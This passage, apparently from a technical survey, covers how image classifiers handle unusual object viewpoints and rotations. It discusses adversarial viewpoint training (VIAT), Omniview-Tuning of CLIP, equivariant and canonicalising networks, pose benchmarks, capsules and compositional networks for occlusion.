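*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), a longer paper on VIAT, reports that the search takes 3 minutes per object on one GPU, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool. At those rates, searching 900 training objects takes 45 hours instead of 7,200. Ruan and colleagues estimate that a full run with ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects takes about 400 GPU-hours.

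The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes and on hard views of the held-out objects:

| Training pictures | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, hard views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, hard views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With usual views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| With random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
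| With VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photographs. Training on random views alone provided about half of VIAT's gain on hard views for ResNet-50 and 71% for ViT-B/16. The test had only 100 held-out objects, so the margin of error on each score could be as large as 10 points, but VIAT's lead over random views is probably real. After VIAT training, both networks did about as well on hard views found by ViewFool as on those found by VIAT's own search method, so the gain wasn't limited to the method used in training.

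The benefit was much smaller on other datasets, most of them made up of photographs:

| Test set | Photographs only | With random views | With VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| CO3D | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| OOWL500 | 51.4% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| MIRO | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% |

MIRO, which shows 120 objects from all around, is the only one of the four with a large gain. The 1.5-point gain on ObjectNet may not come from better handling of pose, because accuracy rose by the same amount on ImageNet-R, a test of drawings and other artistic versions of objects.

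In the longer paper, the gains are much larger on ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 renders from hard viewpoints. The accuracy of Swin-B, a transformer, rose from 24.0% to 79.3%. But the renders are of the same 1,000 objects used for VIAT's training views, so the network had already trained on most of these objects.

For each view, the paper also averages the classifier's answers over small random changes of viewpoint and calculates a radius within which the camera can move and the averaged answer is guaranteed to stay the same. VIAT raised the average radius for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to turns of at most 3, 18 and 7 degrees in the three angles, so the guarantee covers a slightly tilted truck but doesn't extend to an overturned one.

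VIAT also leaves some poses out. Its NeRFs were trained on pictures taken from above each object, so they contain little information about the underside. The search also kept one camera angle within 30 degrees of zero. If a camera is likely to see a truck's chassis, training requires object models with a realistic underside and a search that includes views from below.

### Aligning views in a vision-language encoder

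CLIP and similar encoders learn from captioned images, so images of new views need captions too. Ruan and colleagues built MVCap, a dataset of 4.6 million captioned images. About half are renders, and the rest are frames from videos of real objects, around 30 per object.

A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it also had trouble with unusual views and described the back of a couch as a bed, so Ruan and colleagues included the correct category in its prompt. This keeps the category consistent across views, though other details in a caption could still be wrong.

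They first used CLIP's usual loss. For a batch of N pictures with features z_i and captions with features t_i, one half of it is

L_match = −(1/N) Σ_i log [exp(s(z_i, t_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(z_i, t_k)/τ)]

where s measures similarity and τ is a learned constant. The loss falls as each picture's features move closer to its own caption than to the others. The other half does the same for each caption and the pictures. But captions for two views of the same truck can differ, which may leave the views far apart. Omniview-Tuning adds a second loss that pulls them together:

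1. Average the features of all views of an object to get a central point c_i, giving more weight to views that have close neighbours.
2. Find the five views O_i whose features are farthest from c_i.
3. Train the encoder to bring those five closer to c_i while still matching pictures to captions.

Leaving out a margin term, the combined loss is

L = L_caption + λ Σ_i Σ_{j∈O_i} d(z_ij, c_i)

Here L_caption is the average of the two halves of CLIP's loss, z_ij is the list of features for view j of object i, d is cosine distance and λ is 1. Without caption matching, the encoder could reduce the distances by giving every object the same features.

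To limit damage to what the encoder already knows, Ruan and colleagues left its original weights unchanged and trained small additions. For the largest encoder, these came to 11.8 million parameters out of 428 million. The table gives accuracy before and after tuning:

| Encoder | ImageNet-V+ | Unseen poses in OOD-CV | MIRO | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 37.1 → 59.5% | 46.9 → 52.8% | 33.0 → 35.4% | 66.5 → 67.8% | 75.8 → 65.0% |
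| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.2 → 69.8% | 52.4 → 57.3% | 42.3 → 50.0% | 75.2 → 77.3% | 83.7 → 79.2% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.4 → 75.4% | 58.9 → 57.0% | 48.1 → 46.4% | 79.1 → 77.7% | 84.1 → 84.0% |

The gains on ImageNet-V+ are again inflated, because MVCap includes objects from the same collection as those in ImageNet-V+. OOD-CV's photographs are a better test. Both OpenCLIP encoders improved on them by 5 to 6 points, while the large MetaCLIP encoder, which started out better, got slightly worse.

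Whether tuning preserves ordinary accuracy depends on the test. Ruan and colleagues added ImageNet's training photographs to MVCap, so it isn't surprising that accuracy on ImageNet held up. The smaller OpenCLIP encoder lost 10.8 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 10.7 points on ImageNet-R. The larger encoder lost less on both.

When Ruan and colleagues trained that larger encoder on the new captions without the alignment loss, its average accuracy on the four viewpoint tests rose by at most 4.1 points, compared with 8.9 for the full method. The choice of which views to align mattered much less. In a test with the small encoder, aligning the most distant views did only about one point better than aligning randomly chosen ones.

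The improved encoder didn't help a full vision-language model much on photographs. Ruan and colleagues put a tuned version of OpenAI's CLIP into LLaVA-7B and measured how often its captions named the correct category. Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 46.4% to 46.5% on unseen poses in OOD-CV. LLaVA's later stages had learned to work with the original encoder, so retraining them might help.

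One cycle of searching and training takes about 12 GPU-hours for the small encoders and 60 for the large ones. The small encoders were trained on enough images for three or four cycles, or up to about 50 GPU-hours. That is far less than VIAT requires, but this figure excludes rendering more than two million images and captioning all 4.6 million.

### Using a much larger dataset

A larger collection of photographs can help even if it has the same bias towards usual views. Suppose one truck photograph in 1,000 shows an overturned truck. A collection with 1,300 truck photographs would contain about one such picture, while a collection with a million would contain about 1,000. This is an inefficient way to collect unusual views, because each one comes with 999 ordinary photographs. Controlled experiments have shown that extra pictures help much less than extra variety.

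Scale has not removed the problem in pretrained networks. The best of the 38 networks that Abbas and Deny tested, with 480 million parameters, still had a drop of 14.5 points. A network with 66 million parameters did much worse after the same training.

Results for CLIP-type encoders, gathered by Ruan and colleagues, allow a comparison within the same network design:

| Encoder and training pairs | ViT-L/14, ImageNet-V+ | ViT-L/14, OOD-CV poses | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-V+ | ViT-B/16, OOD-CV poses |
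|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, 400 million | 45.8% | 47.9% | 36.9% | 53.4% |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | 53.2% | 52.4% | 44.2% | 48.5% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion | 66.4% | 58.9% | 49.6% | 48.9% |

On renders, networks trained on more data are more accurate for both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. On photographs, this holds only for ViT-L/14, and OpenAI's encoder is the most accurate of the three ViT-B/16 networks. The amount of data can't fully explain the results on renders either. The ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs scores 7 points higher than the one trained on 400 million, and the one trained on 2.5 billion scores another 13 points higher. The choice of pictures and captions probably matters too.

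Large models are also still much less accurate from some viewpoints than from others. The longer VIAT paper tested the largest version of BLIP-2, a 2023 vision-language model. The model correctly named the object in 83.8% of ordinary renders but in only 57.9% of renders of the same objects from hard viewpoints. Newer models may do better, but their developers seldom disclose which poses the training data contains.

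Pictures that show the same thing from several positions may be more useful for training than the same number of unrelated photographs. VGGT's success at comparing 3D shapes is indirect evidence for this.

A large dataset takes the most resources to build but often the fewest to use, because other organisations have released encoders trained on such datasets. Without any tuning, MetaCLIP's ViT-L/14 averaged 62.7% on the four viewpoint tests, about the same as OpenCLIP's after Omniview-Tuning (62.3%). It also scored higher on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Comparing several released encoders before rendering anything makes sense.

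### A worked choice

Suppose a team has photographs of 100 classes of object, 3D models for 40 of them and enough money for 100,000 training renders. Each of the 40 classes has six models. The team keeps one model per class for testing, so it has 200 left for training and can render each of them 500 times.

After choosing the best available encoder, the team should add random in-plane rotations to the photographs of all 100 classes, except where a turn changes the label. This costs no renders. It also means that the renders only need to cover the direction from which the camera sees the object, since a program can supply the in-plane rotation. To have a render within r degrees of every direction, the team needs about

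N ≈ 2.4 / (1 − cos r)

renders per object. For r = 10 degrees, N is about 160. Rendering 18 in-plane rotations for each direction as well would take 2,880 renders, far more than the 500 available. If the team saves each object without a background, it can turn the object separately and paste it onto an upright scene, which is the case that rotating whole pictures leaves out. The shading will be slightly wrong after a large turn.

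Using two kinds of lighting for each direction takes 320 renders per object, or 64,000 in all. The other 36,000 can go to hard views. A full VIAT search for these views would take too many renders, since its first stage alone renders 100 viewpoints 50 times, or 5,000 images per object and a million for 200 objects. Instead, the team can run its current classifier on the first 64,000 renders to find the directions with the highest loss in each class, discard views in which people can't recognise the object either, and use the remaining renders near the directions that are left.

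Failures on the 60 classes without models are harder to fix. VIAT's held-out objects belonged to classes it had trained on, so its results don't show that the benefit extends to other classes. In the airplane experiments in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, training on some objects in every pose improved recognition of the others almost only in poses that looked like in-plane rotations.

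The renders could even reduce accuracy on the 60 classes without models. If only the 40 modelled classes appear from below, the network may learn to associate that view with those 40. For at least some of the other classes, the team should film real objects from many angles, laying them on their sides or upside down where possible. Filming five objects in each of the 60 classes and taking 30 frames of each object would give 9,000 pictures.

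The team should then measure accuracy on photographs of unusual poses separately for the two groups of classes. If accuracy rises for the 40 classes but falls for the 60, the team should reduce the share of renders in training and spend any further money on models or videos of the 60.

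## Building rotation invariance into the model

Training on rotated pictures teaches a network about rotation by example, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer for a picture and its rotated copy. A designer can build that guarantee into the network, or add a step that turns each picture upright before classification. Both approaches can work well for in-plane rotation but are much less effective for rotation in depth.

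### Averaging over four quarter-turns

For a network f, a picture x and a rotation g, invariance means f(gx) = f(x) and equivariance means f(gx) = g′f(x), where g′ is the matching change in the output. Any network becomes invariant to quarter-turns if a program runs it on four rotated copies and averages the scores. With r for a turn of 90 degrees, the average is

F(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)]

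If someone turns the picture first, the average becomes

F(rx) = ¼ [f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x) + f(r⁴x)]

Four quarter-turns return the picture to its original position, so r⁴x = x and both sums contain the same four terms. The argument works because rotations by multiples of 90 degrees form a group, meaning that combining any two gives another in the group and each can be reversed by another. A 45-degree turn is outside this group and produces four different copies, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

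Suppose the network gives "fire truck" a probability of 0.9 for the upright picture and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 for the other three. The average is 0.5 whichever way up the picture arrives, so the prediction is consistent but much less confident. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, using CLIP on small photographs turned to one of eight angles. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, averaging raised accuracy from 65.4% to 82.8%, while finding the upright copy and classifying only that one raised it to 93.7%.

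### Rotating the filters

A convolutional network already shares its filters between positions. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended the sharing to rotations. For quarter-turns, the method works like this:

1. Take one learned filter, such as a detector for vertical edges, and make copies turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
2. Slide all four over the picture. One set of weights now produces four maps, one per orientation.
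3. In the next layer, give each filter four slices, one for each orientation map. To make a rotated copy of this filter, turn every slice by 90 degrees and also move it one place along the cycle of orientations.
4. Add further layers in the same way, with one bias for all four maps of a filter.
5. After the last convolution, keep only the largest of the four values at each position, then combine the positions to get a label.

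Suppose the four copies of a filter respond with 7, 1, 0 and 2 at some point on a truck. After a quarter-turn of the picture, they respond with 2, 7, 1 and 0 at the corresponding point. The values have shifted by one place, so the layer is equivariant. Their maximum is still 7, so information about orientation is lost only in step 5, when the maximum is taken.

Because of step 3, a filter can detect a ladder that runs parallel to the truck's body at any angle of the truck. If every layer kept only the maximum, later layers could detect that a ladder and a body were present but not the angle between them. Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits at random angles. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of the digits, one that took the maximum after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that took it only at the end misclassified 2.28%.

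The extra maps take more computation. To keep the number of weights the same, Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters. Each filter produces four maps, so a layer has twice as many input and output maps and needs about four times as many multiplications. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison on ImageNet in which rotation-invariant ResNets typically beat ordinary ones with the same number of parameters but took far longer to train.

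These layers suit pictures with no right way up, such as the tissue images in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018). They can also help with upright photographs. Rotating the filters by quarter-turns cut the CIFAR-10 error of one of Cohen and Welling's networks from 9.44% to 8.84%, and mirroring them as well cut it to 7.59%. This is probably because edges and corners appear at many angles even when the objects are upright.

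### Why a turn in depth is different

These methods require computing the picture of the turned object from the original picture. Two fire trucks can give the same picture x from the left even if only one has a hose reel on its right side. After half a turn about the vertical axis, they give different pictures. No transformation g of the picture alone can produce the correct new view for both trucks, so there are no transformed pictures to average over and no rule for copying the filters.

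Building planar rotation invariance into a network also covers the poses that networks already handle best without it, as the airplane experiments in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* showed.

A 3D input removes part of the difficulty. If the input is a list of points on the object's surface, turning the object changes each point p to Rp, where R is the rotation matrix, so a network can be equivariant to turns in depth as well. But a scanner in one position still can't record the far side of the object.

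Another option is to learn features that a program can rotate. During training, the network receives two pictures of one object, x₁ and x₂, with a known rotation R between them. Besides the usual loss for labels, it has a penalty

‖f(x₂) − M(R) f(x₁)‖²

where M(R) is a matrix that plays the part of R among the features. To keep the penalty low, the features of the left side have to include a guess about the right side. The guess may be good for a typical truck, but no amount of training can make it right for both trucks with identical left sides. It may also fail for kinds of object that were absent from training, so this is equivariance without a guarantee. (Models with an explicit 3D shape have to make the same guess about hidden surfaces.)

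### Whether built-in symmetry pays in large models

Equivariant networks need not require as much computation as the early ones did. For example, a network that is equivariant only to mirroring can use some features that stay the same when the image is mirrored and others that change sign. A linear layer that mixed the two kinds would produce features that do neither, so an equivariant layer must set the mixing weights to zero and can skip those multiplications. *Flopping for FLOPs* reports that networks built this way match or exceed the accuracy of ordinary ones as they are scaled up, with half the arithmetic.

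Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, did the same for quarter-turns and mirror images together, a group of eight transformations. For every eight features, an ordinary linear layer needs 64 multiplications and theirs needs 12. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet with these layers in the first half of the network. The invariant version then discards orientation, while the hybrid version continues with ordinary layers that can use it. The table shows the largest size they trained:

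| Network | Accuracy, upright | Change on rotated pictures | Operations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | −12.6 points | 168 billion |
| Invariant | 84.7% | 0.0 points | 104 billion |
| Hybrid | 85.0% | −13.4 points | 102 billion |

The invariant network lost no accuracy on rotated images, although it wasn't trained on any. A loss of exactly zero suggests that the test used quarter-turns, since the design guarantees invariance only for those. The network did 38% less arithmetic but ran only 15% faster, because smaller matrix multiplications leave a GPU partly idle. The speed advantage grows with network size, but Nordström and colleagues didn't train the largest networks they timed, so the accuracy of those is unknown.

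The hybrid network did slightly better on upright pictures in both sizes tested. Nordström and colleagues suggest that the direction of "up" is useful information in ImageNet that an invariant network can't use. On white blood cells, which have no usual orientation, the invariant network beat the ordinary one on most measures.

*A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) extends the approach to other sets of planar rotations and reflections. One of its designs divides the image into hexagons, which lets the model handle 60-degree rotations. The accuracy gains at equal parameter counts are preliminary.

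Studies of scaling outside image recognition also favour built-in symmetry. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how rigid bodies interact, and the equivariant ones performed better at every amount of computation tested. With data augmentation, ordinary transformers learned as much from the same data, but only after enough passes through it. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) concludes that equivariance matters more as models grow, though it notes that several successful models of proteins and molecules are not equivariant. These results may not carry over to recognising trucks, because the laws of physics are the same in every direction, whereas photographs have a usual way up. For photographs, the best-supported benefit of built-in symmetry so far is equal accuracy with less computation.

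### What ordinary networks learn without it

Ordinary networks become partly equivariant through training. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured this in 410 pretrained classifiers. They calculated how fast a network's output starts to change as the picture begins to turn or shift:

error = average over pictures of ‖ d/dt [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0 ‖² / (number of outputs)

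Here g_t rotates the image by a small angle t, and g_t⁻¹ rotates the output back if the output is also laid out like an image. An error of zero means that a tiny rotation of the input rotates an image-like output by the same angle and leaves any other output unchanged.

More accurate classifiers had smaller errors for shifts, rotations and shears. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks did no better than transformers, although convolution is supposed to handle shifts by design. Larger networks, more data and better training each reduced the error for shifts more than a filter designed to reduce it did. However, the measure concerns tiny changes, so a network with small errors could still fail on an upside-down truck, as the ordinary transformer's loss of 12.6 points suggests.

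Learned equivariance was also weaker on unfamiliar images, with larger errors on test photographs than on training photographs, and larger still on medical images. Gruver and colleagues' pretrained transformer did reach a 1.14% error rate on the rotated digits, better than Cohen and Welling's 2.28% but worse than the best equivariant network's 0.68%. However, they had fine-tuned it on digits at every angle, so the result shows that a transformer can learn rotation from examples but gives little evidence of how it would handle angles missing from them.

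Gruver and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which small shifts or rotations changed a network's answer dramatically. They trace much of the problem to aliasing, which occurs when a network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. For example, keeping every second value in the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, but shifting the row by one pixel first gives 1, 1, 1. Averaging neighbouring values before discarding any would give 0.5 in both cases. Activation functions add to the problem because they create fine detail that the maps are too coarse to represent. These networks date from 2022 or before. Later ones may be steadier, but the trend with scale doesn't imply that the errors vanish.

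### Turning the picture upright first

Canonicalisation leaves the classifier as it is and changes the picture. A program tries a set of transformations, gives each result a score called an energy, and passes the one with the lowest energy to the classifier:

t* = argmin_t E(t(x)), answer = f(t*(x))

If the rotations form a group, this method is invariant for the same reason that averaging is. A rotated picture produces the same set of candidates, so the method chooses the same one, barring ties. Invariance doesn't require a sensible energy. A rule that always chose the copy with the darkest top-left corner would give consistent answers, but many would be wrong because it might always choose an upside-down copy of the truck.

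Earlier canonicalisers learned the energy, or the rotation itself, from the target dataset. Singhal and colleagues instead use models already trained on a vast number of photographs. Their method, FoCal, can combine two energies. One comes from CLIP and is low when some label fits the picture much better than labels do on average. The other comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and is low when the generator can accurately remove noise added to the picture. FoCal needs no further training, though the team tuned its settings for accuracy on a small set of pictures.

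They tested it on ImageNet photographs, upright and at a random one of eight angles. PRLC is a learned canonicaliser, here trained on a smaller dataset:

| Method | ViT, upright | ViT, rotated | CLIP, upright | CLIP, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 58.8% | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| PRLC | 63.7% | 60.5% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| FoCal | 72.7% | 71.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Correct angle known | 79.4% | 77.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |

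With the ViT classifier, FoCal gained 12.4 points on rotated pictures but lost 6.7 on upright ones, because it sometimes turned them away from upright. It therefore yields a net gain only when more than about 35% of the pictures are at random angles and the rest are upright. For CLIP the threshold is about 22%. Most photographs are upright, so a user would want to skip the search for them. In a preliminary test, comparing a picture with its two quarter-turned copies distinguished upright pictures from others 95% of the time.

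PRLC did poorly here partly because the pictures were unfamiliar. On the datasets PRLC was built for, FoCal beat it by only 0.4 to 2.2 points on rotated pictures. Ordinary augmentation can also be competitive with FoCal. A small network on CIFAR-10 scored 72.0% on rotated tests when trained on rotated pictures, 72.1% with FoCal, and 73.2% with both. But a larger network did better with FoCal (95.6%) than with augmentation (90.1%).

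To handle turns in depth, FoCal uses a generator called TRELLIS to build a 3D model from the single picture, then renders the model from 60 directions and chooses among the renders. In a test on a filtered part of Objaverse, which started from the view of each object that the classifier did worst on, accuracy rose from 12% to 62%. A randomly chosen render scored 56%, so choosing well added only 6 percentage points. The rest of the gain came from replacing the worst view, since almost any other view is an improvement.

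The same problem affects the test on real video frames from CO3D. Singhal and colleagues picked frames for which the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.3, and its accuracy on them was 5.7%. FoCal raised accuracy to 49.5%, but using one fixed view of the generated model gave 45.9%, and rotating the frame at random in its plane gave 38.8%. FoCal's choice of view therefore added 3.6 points over a fixed view, and the large overall gain mostly reflects how the team selected the frames.

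The search can also choose a plausible but wrong view. CLIP's energy is low when any label fits well, so the chosen view may be one in which the object looks like something else. With CLIP's energy alone, FoCal found the correct in-plane angle in 68.9% of cases, compared with 89.5% with both energies. For rotations in depth, surfaces that the generator invents can also lead to a wrong choice.

Computing time is another drawback. Trying eight rotations with both energies takes about 56 times as much arithmetic as running CLIP once, and the search in depth took 13 seconds per picture.

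### What too much invariance loses

In some typefaces, a 9 is exactly a 6 turned upside down. A network that is invariant to half-turns must then give both the same label, and a canonicaliser must turn both into the same figure. Handwritten 6s and 9s usually differ in their strokes as well as their orientation. If they differed only by a half-turn, guessing between them would cause errors on about 10% of the rotated digits, since the two make up about a fifth of the set, but Cohen and Welling reported an error rate of 2.28%.

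A robot can't choose its grip on a mug from rotation-invariant features, since they don't contain the mug's pose. An equivariant network avoids this problem if the robot's controller uses the network's feature maps from before the step that takes the maximum. A canonicaliser can also keep the pose, because the reverse of the rotation it applied is the mug's original rotation.

Most encoders in use have no such built-in symmetry, so how much pose they retain is a matter for measurement. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested 31 of them on 125 objects, without any further training. For each object they had 162 renders in known poses. A program compared the features of a new picture with those of every render and ranked the renders by similarity. A render whose pose is Δ degrees from the true one has a relevance of

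rel = 1 − Δ/180

The score adds up the relevance of the top five, with less weight for lower places, and divides by the best possible total:

score = Σ_i [rel_i / log₂(i + 1)] / (the same sum for the ideal ranking)

For symmetrical objects, Δ is the smallest angle to any pose that looks the same.

When the new picture was also a render, the encoders averaged 0.91, and 8% of the top five matches were more than 90 degrees off. With real photographs, the average fell to 0.63 and that share rose to 44%. For an object without symmetry in a random pose, a guess would be that far off 82% of the time. Nearly half the objects have some symmetry, which makes guessing easier. Even so, the encoders seem to keep a fair amount of pose information, though far too little for a robot to rely on the closest match.

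The program compared photographs with renders, so differences in lighting and texture, and objects partly hidden in the photographs, could also have contributed to the fall from 0.91 to 0.63. The fall therefore doesn't show that encoders discard pose when given photographs, and a trained probe might recover more pose information.

How an encoder is trained may affect what information it keeps. In the last layer, after a small correction to the rankings, DINOv2 encoders averaged 0.74 on photographs, CLIP encoders 0.63 and DeiT III, which was trained on labels, 0.52. Training on labels rewards a network for giving every view of a mug the same answer, which might explain DeiT III's low score, but the encoders also differ in their training data. Size mattered less than one might expect, since DINOv3's smallest version, with 21 million parameters, scored about as well as a DINOv2 with 1.1 billion.

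On renders, the last layer was almost never the best, and most encoders did best at a layer a little under halfway through. On photographs, the best layer was usually about 70% of the way through or at the end. For work that depends on pose, Yeasmin and colleagues recommend taking features from 45% to 70% of the way through a small or medium DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoder.

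## Representing objects by parts and 3D shape

A network can also represent an object explicitly, as a set of parts or as a 3D shape. In such a representation, an overturned truck has the same parts in the same places on the truck, and only its pose is new. Psychologists debated whether people recognise objects this way before anyone built the networks described here.

### Parts or stored views

In 1987, Irving Biederman proposed that the visual system recognises an object by dividing it into simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and recording how they fit together. He called the volumes geons and the theory recognition by components. People can identify a geon from almost any direction because some properties of its edges, such as straightness, look the same when the viewpoint changes. A fire truck should therefore be about equally easy to recognise from any direction that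 shows the same geons in the same relations.

Michael Tarr, Heinrich Bülthoff, Tomaso Poggio and Shimon Edelman developed view-based theories instead. In these, people store the views they have seen and compare each new image with them. A simple version adds up the similarity to each stored view v_i, where d is the angle between two views:

score(v) = Σ_i exp(−d(v, v_i)² / 2σ²)

Suppose someone has seen an object from 0 and 60 degrees, and σ is 30 degrees. A new view at 30 degrees scores 1.21, while one at 90 degrees scores 0.62, although both are 30 degrees from the nearest stored view. The theory predicts that recognition gets worse with distance from the stored views, and that views between them are easier to recognize than views beyond them.

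Bülthoff and Edelman found this pattern when people learned to recognise unfamiliar objects such as bent wires. View-based theories also explain why people take longer to name objects that are turned further from upright. Biederman's theory allows for some of that delay, because relations such as "above" change when an object turns over.

The best evidence that people recognize objects by their components came from drawings with some lines removed. People could still name the object if the remaining lines let them recover the parts, but they often failed when the same amount of line was missing at the corners and joints. Biederman also argued that bent wires were a poor test, because every wire consists of the same kind of part. He expected people to recognize an object equally well from different viewpoints only when it has distinctive parts and those parts stay in view. Tarr and others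 replied that viewpoint affected recognition even for objects built from distinct geons.

Both theories predict that a truck will be hard to recognize from below, because the chassis shows different parts and resembles no stored view. Their predictions differ most when an unfamiliar view shows familiar parts.

### Capsules

Capsule networks are an attempt to make a network represent parts and their poses. A capsule is a group of neurons that stands for one part or object. It outputs the probability that the part is present, along with a 4 × 4 matrix M for the part's pose. Each part then predicts, or votes for, the pose of the whole:

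V_ij = M_i W_ij

Here W_ij is a learned matrix that relates part i to object j and doesn't depend on viewpoint. If turning the truck multiplies every part's pose by a matrix T, each vote becomes T M_i W_ij = T V_ij. Since T is the same for every vote, votes that agreed before the turn still agree, as *Learning with Capsules* (2022) explains.

Suppose poses are plain angles instead of matrices, and a truck's ladder always points 10 degrees higher than its body. A cab at 40 degrees votes for a truck at 40 degrees, and so does a ladder at 50. If the truck turns by 90 degrees, both vote for 130, so they still agree. If only the ladder moves, the votes disagree. Capsules are therefore tolerant of changes in pose but sensitive to the arrangement of parts.

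The network finds agreement through a procedure called EM routing, which *An Efficient Approach for Using Expectation Maximization Algorithm in Capsule Networks* (2019) describes as a form of clustering:

1. Start with a rough assignment of parts to possible objects.
2. For each object, calculate the mean and spread of the votes from its parts.
3. Assign each part more strongly to the objects whose mean is close to its vote.
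4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. An object whose votes form a tight cluster becomes active.

The best-known test of capsules on new viewpoints uses smallNORB, a set of greyscale pictures of 50 toys. The toys fall into five classes, such as trucks and animals, and each is shown from 18 azimuths and nine elevations (*An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains*, 2019). *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) trained networks on six neighbouring azimuths and tested them on different toys seen from the other twelve. It matched the networks' accuracy on familiar viewpoints before comparing them on new ones, so that a generally better network would have no advantage. Its own capsules, which find agreement without repeated rounds of routing, scored 86.9% on the new azimuths, ahead of both an ordinary convolutional network and capsules with EM routing. On higher elevations than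 in training, they scored 86.6%, better than the convolutional network but slightly worse than EM routing.

Some test azimuths were 120 degrees from the nearest training azimuth, so this is a harder test than holding out a narrow range. But no toy was tipped over, and every picture showed a single toy against a plain background.

The leading capsule results that *Limitation of capsule networks* (2019) lists are all on small images, such as digits, clothes and the smallNORB toys. One likely reason capsules didn't spread to large photograph collections is that they need so much memory and computation. Suppose a network detects 32 kinds of part at each of 14 × 14 positions and has 1,000 classes. If every part votes for every class, that makes about 6.3 million votes of 16 numbers each, or some 400 megabytes per image at 32-bit precision. Routing then has to process those votes, often several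 times. Photographs also contain cluttered backgrounds, whose parts belong to none of the classes, and the capsule for each part has to estimate a 3D pose from a flat image.

### Parts, viewpoints and occluders

Compositional networks avoid estimating the pose of each part. They record where each part usually appears in the picture and keep a separate record for each group of similar views. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, built them on top of ordinary pretrained networks:

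1. Run the network on the training pictures and collect the features at every position.
2. Cluster the features. Many clusters correspond to recognisable parts, such as the side of a school bus or the top of a bicycle wheel.
3. Divide each class's pictures into four groups with similar layouts, which tend to be different viewpoints.
4. For each group, learn how likely each cluster is at each position.
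5. Learn five occluder models from photographs that contain none of the objects. These describe which clusters are common in general, with no information about position.

Let f_i be the features at position i, and μ_k the centre of cluster k, with both scaled to length one. The likelihood of the whole picture for class y and viewpoint group m is

p(F | y, m) = Π_i E_i, where E_i = Σ_k α_ik p(f_i | k) and p(f_i | k) ∝ exp(σ μ_k · f_i)

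The weight α_ik is the expected share of cluster k at position i for that class and group. Without an occluder model, one hidden part could ruin the product. The network therefore compares E_i with the occluder likelihood O_i at each position and uses whichever is higher:

score(y) = max_m Σ_i log max(E_i, O_i)

In an invented picture with only three positions, a bush hides the truck's wheels. At the left position, the side-view truck model assigns weight 0.9 to a cab window and 0.1 to a mirror. If the likelihoods of the features under those two clusters are 0.85 and 0.35, then E = 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80. The table gives E at all three positions, and O is 0.1 at each.

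| Model | Left | Top | Bottom (hidden) | Product of E | Product with occluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, side | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.048 |
| Truck, front | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Bus, side | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Without the occluder model, the bus scores higher than the truck because the bus model fits a bush slightly less badly than the truck model does. Adding the occluder model gives the truck a much higher score than the bus, and the network also identifies which position is hidden.

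Kortylewski and colleagues tested this on vehicles that were 0% to 80% covered. An ordinary ResNeXt, a convolutional network, averaged 83.4%, and the compositional version averaged 94.1%. When other objects covered 60% to 80% of the vehicle, the ordinary network scored 55.9% and the compositional version scored 83.3%. Both scored 99.7% on vehicles in full view.

Most of this advantage disappeared when the ordinary network had also seen covered objects in training. On photographs with real occlusion, the compositional network scored 94.8% and the ordinary network 88.5% when both had trained on vehicles in full view. After both had trained on pictures with pasted occluders, the scores were 95.0% and 94.1%. So the built-in occluder model mainly removed the need for such training pictures.

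The compositional network's lead was also smaller with more classes. With 60% to 80% of the object covered, it beat a ResNeXt trained with masked patches by 8.4 points on 25 ImageNet classes and by 5.5 points on 100. On 100 classes with nothing covered, it scored lower than the ResNeXt, at 94.2% against 97.1%.

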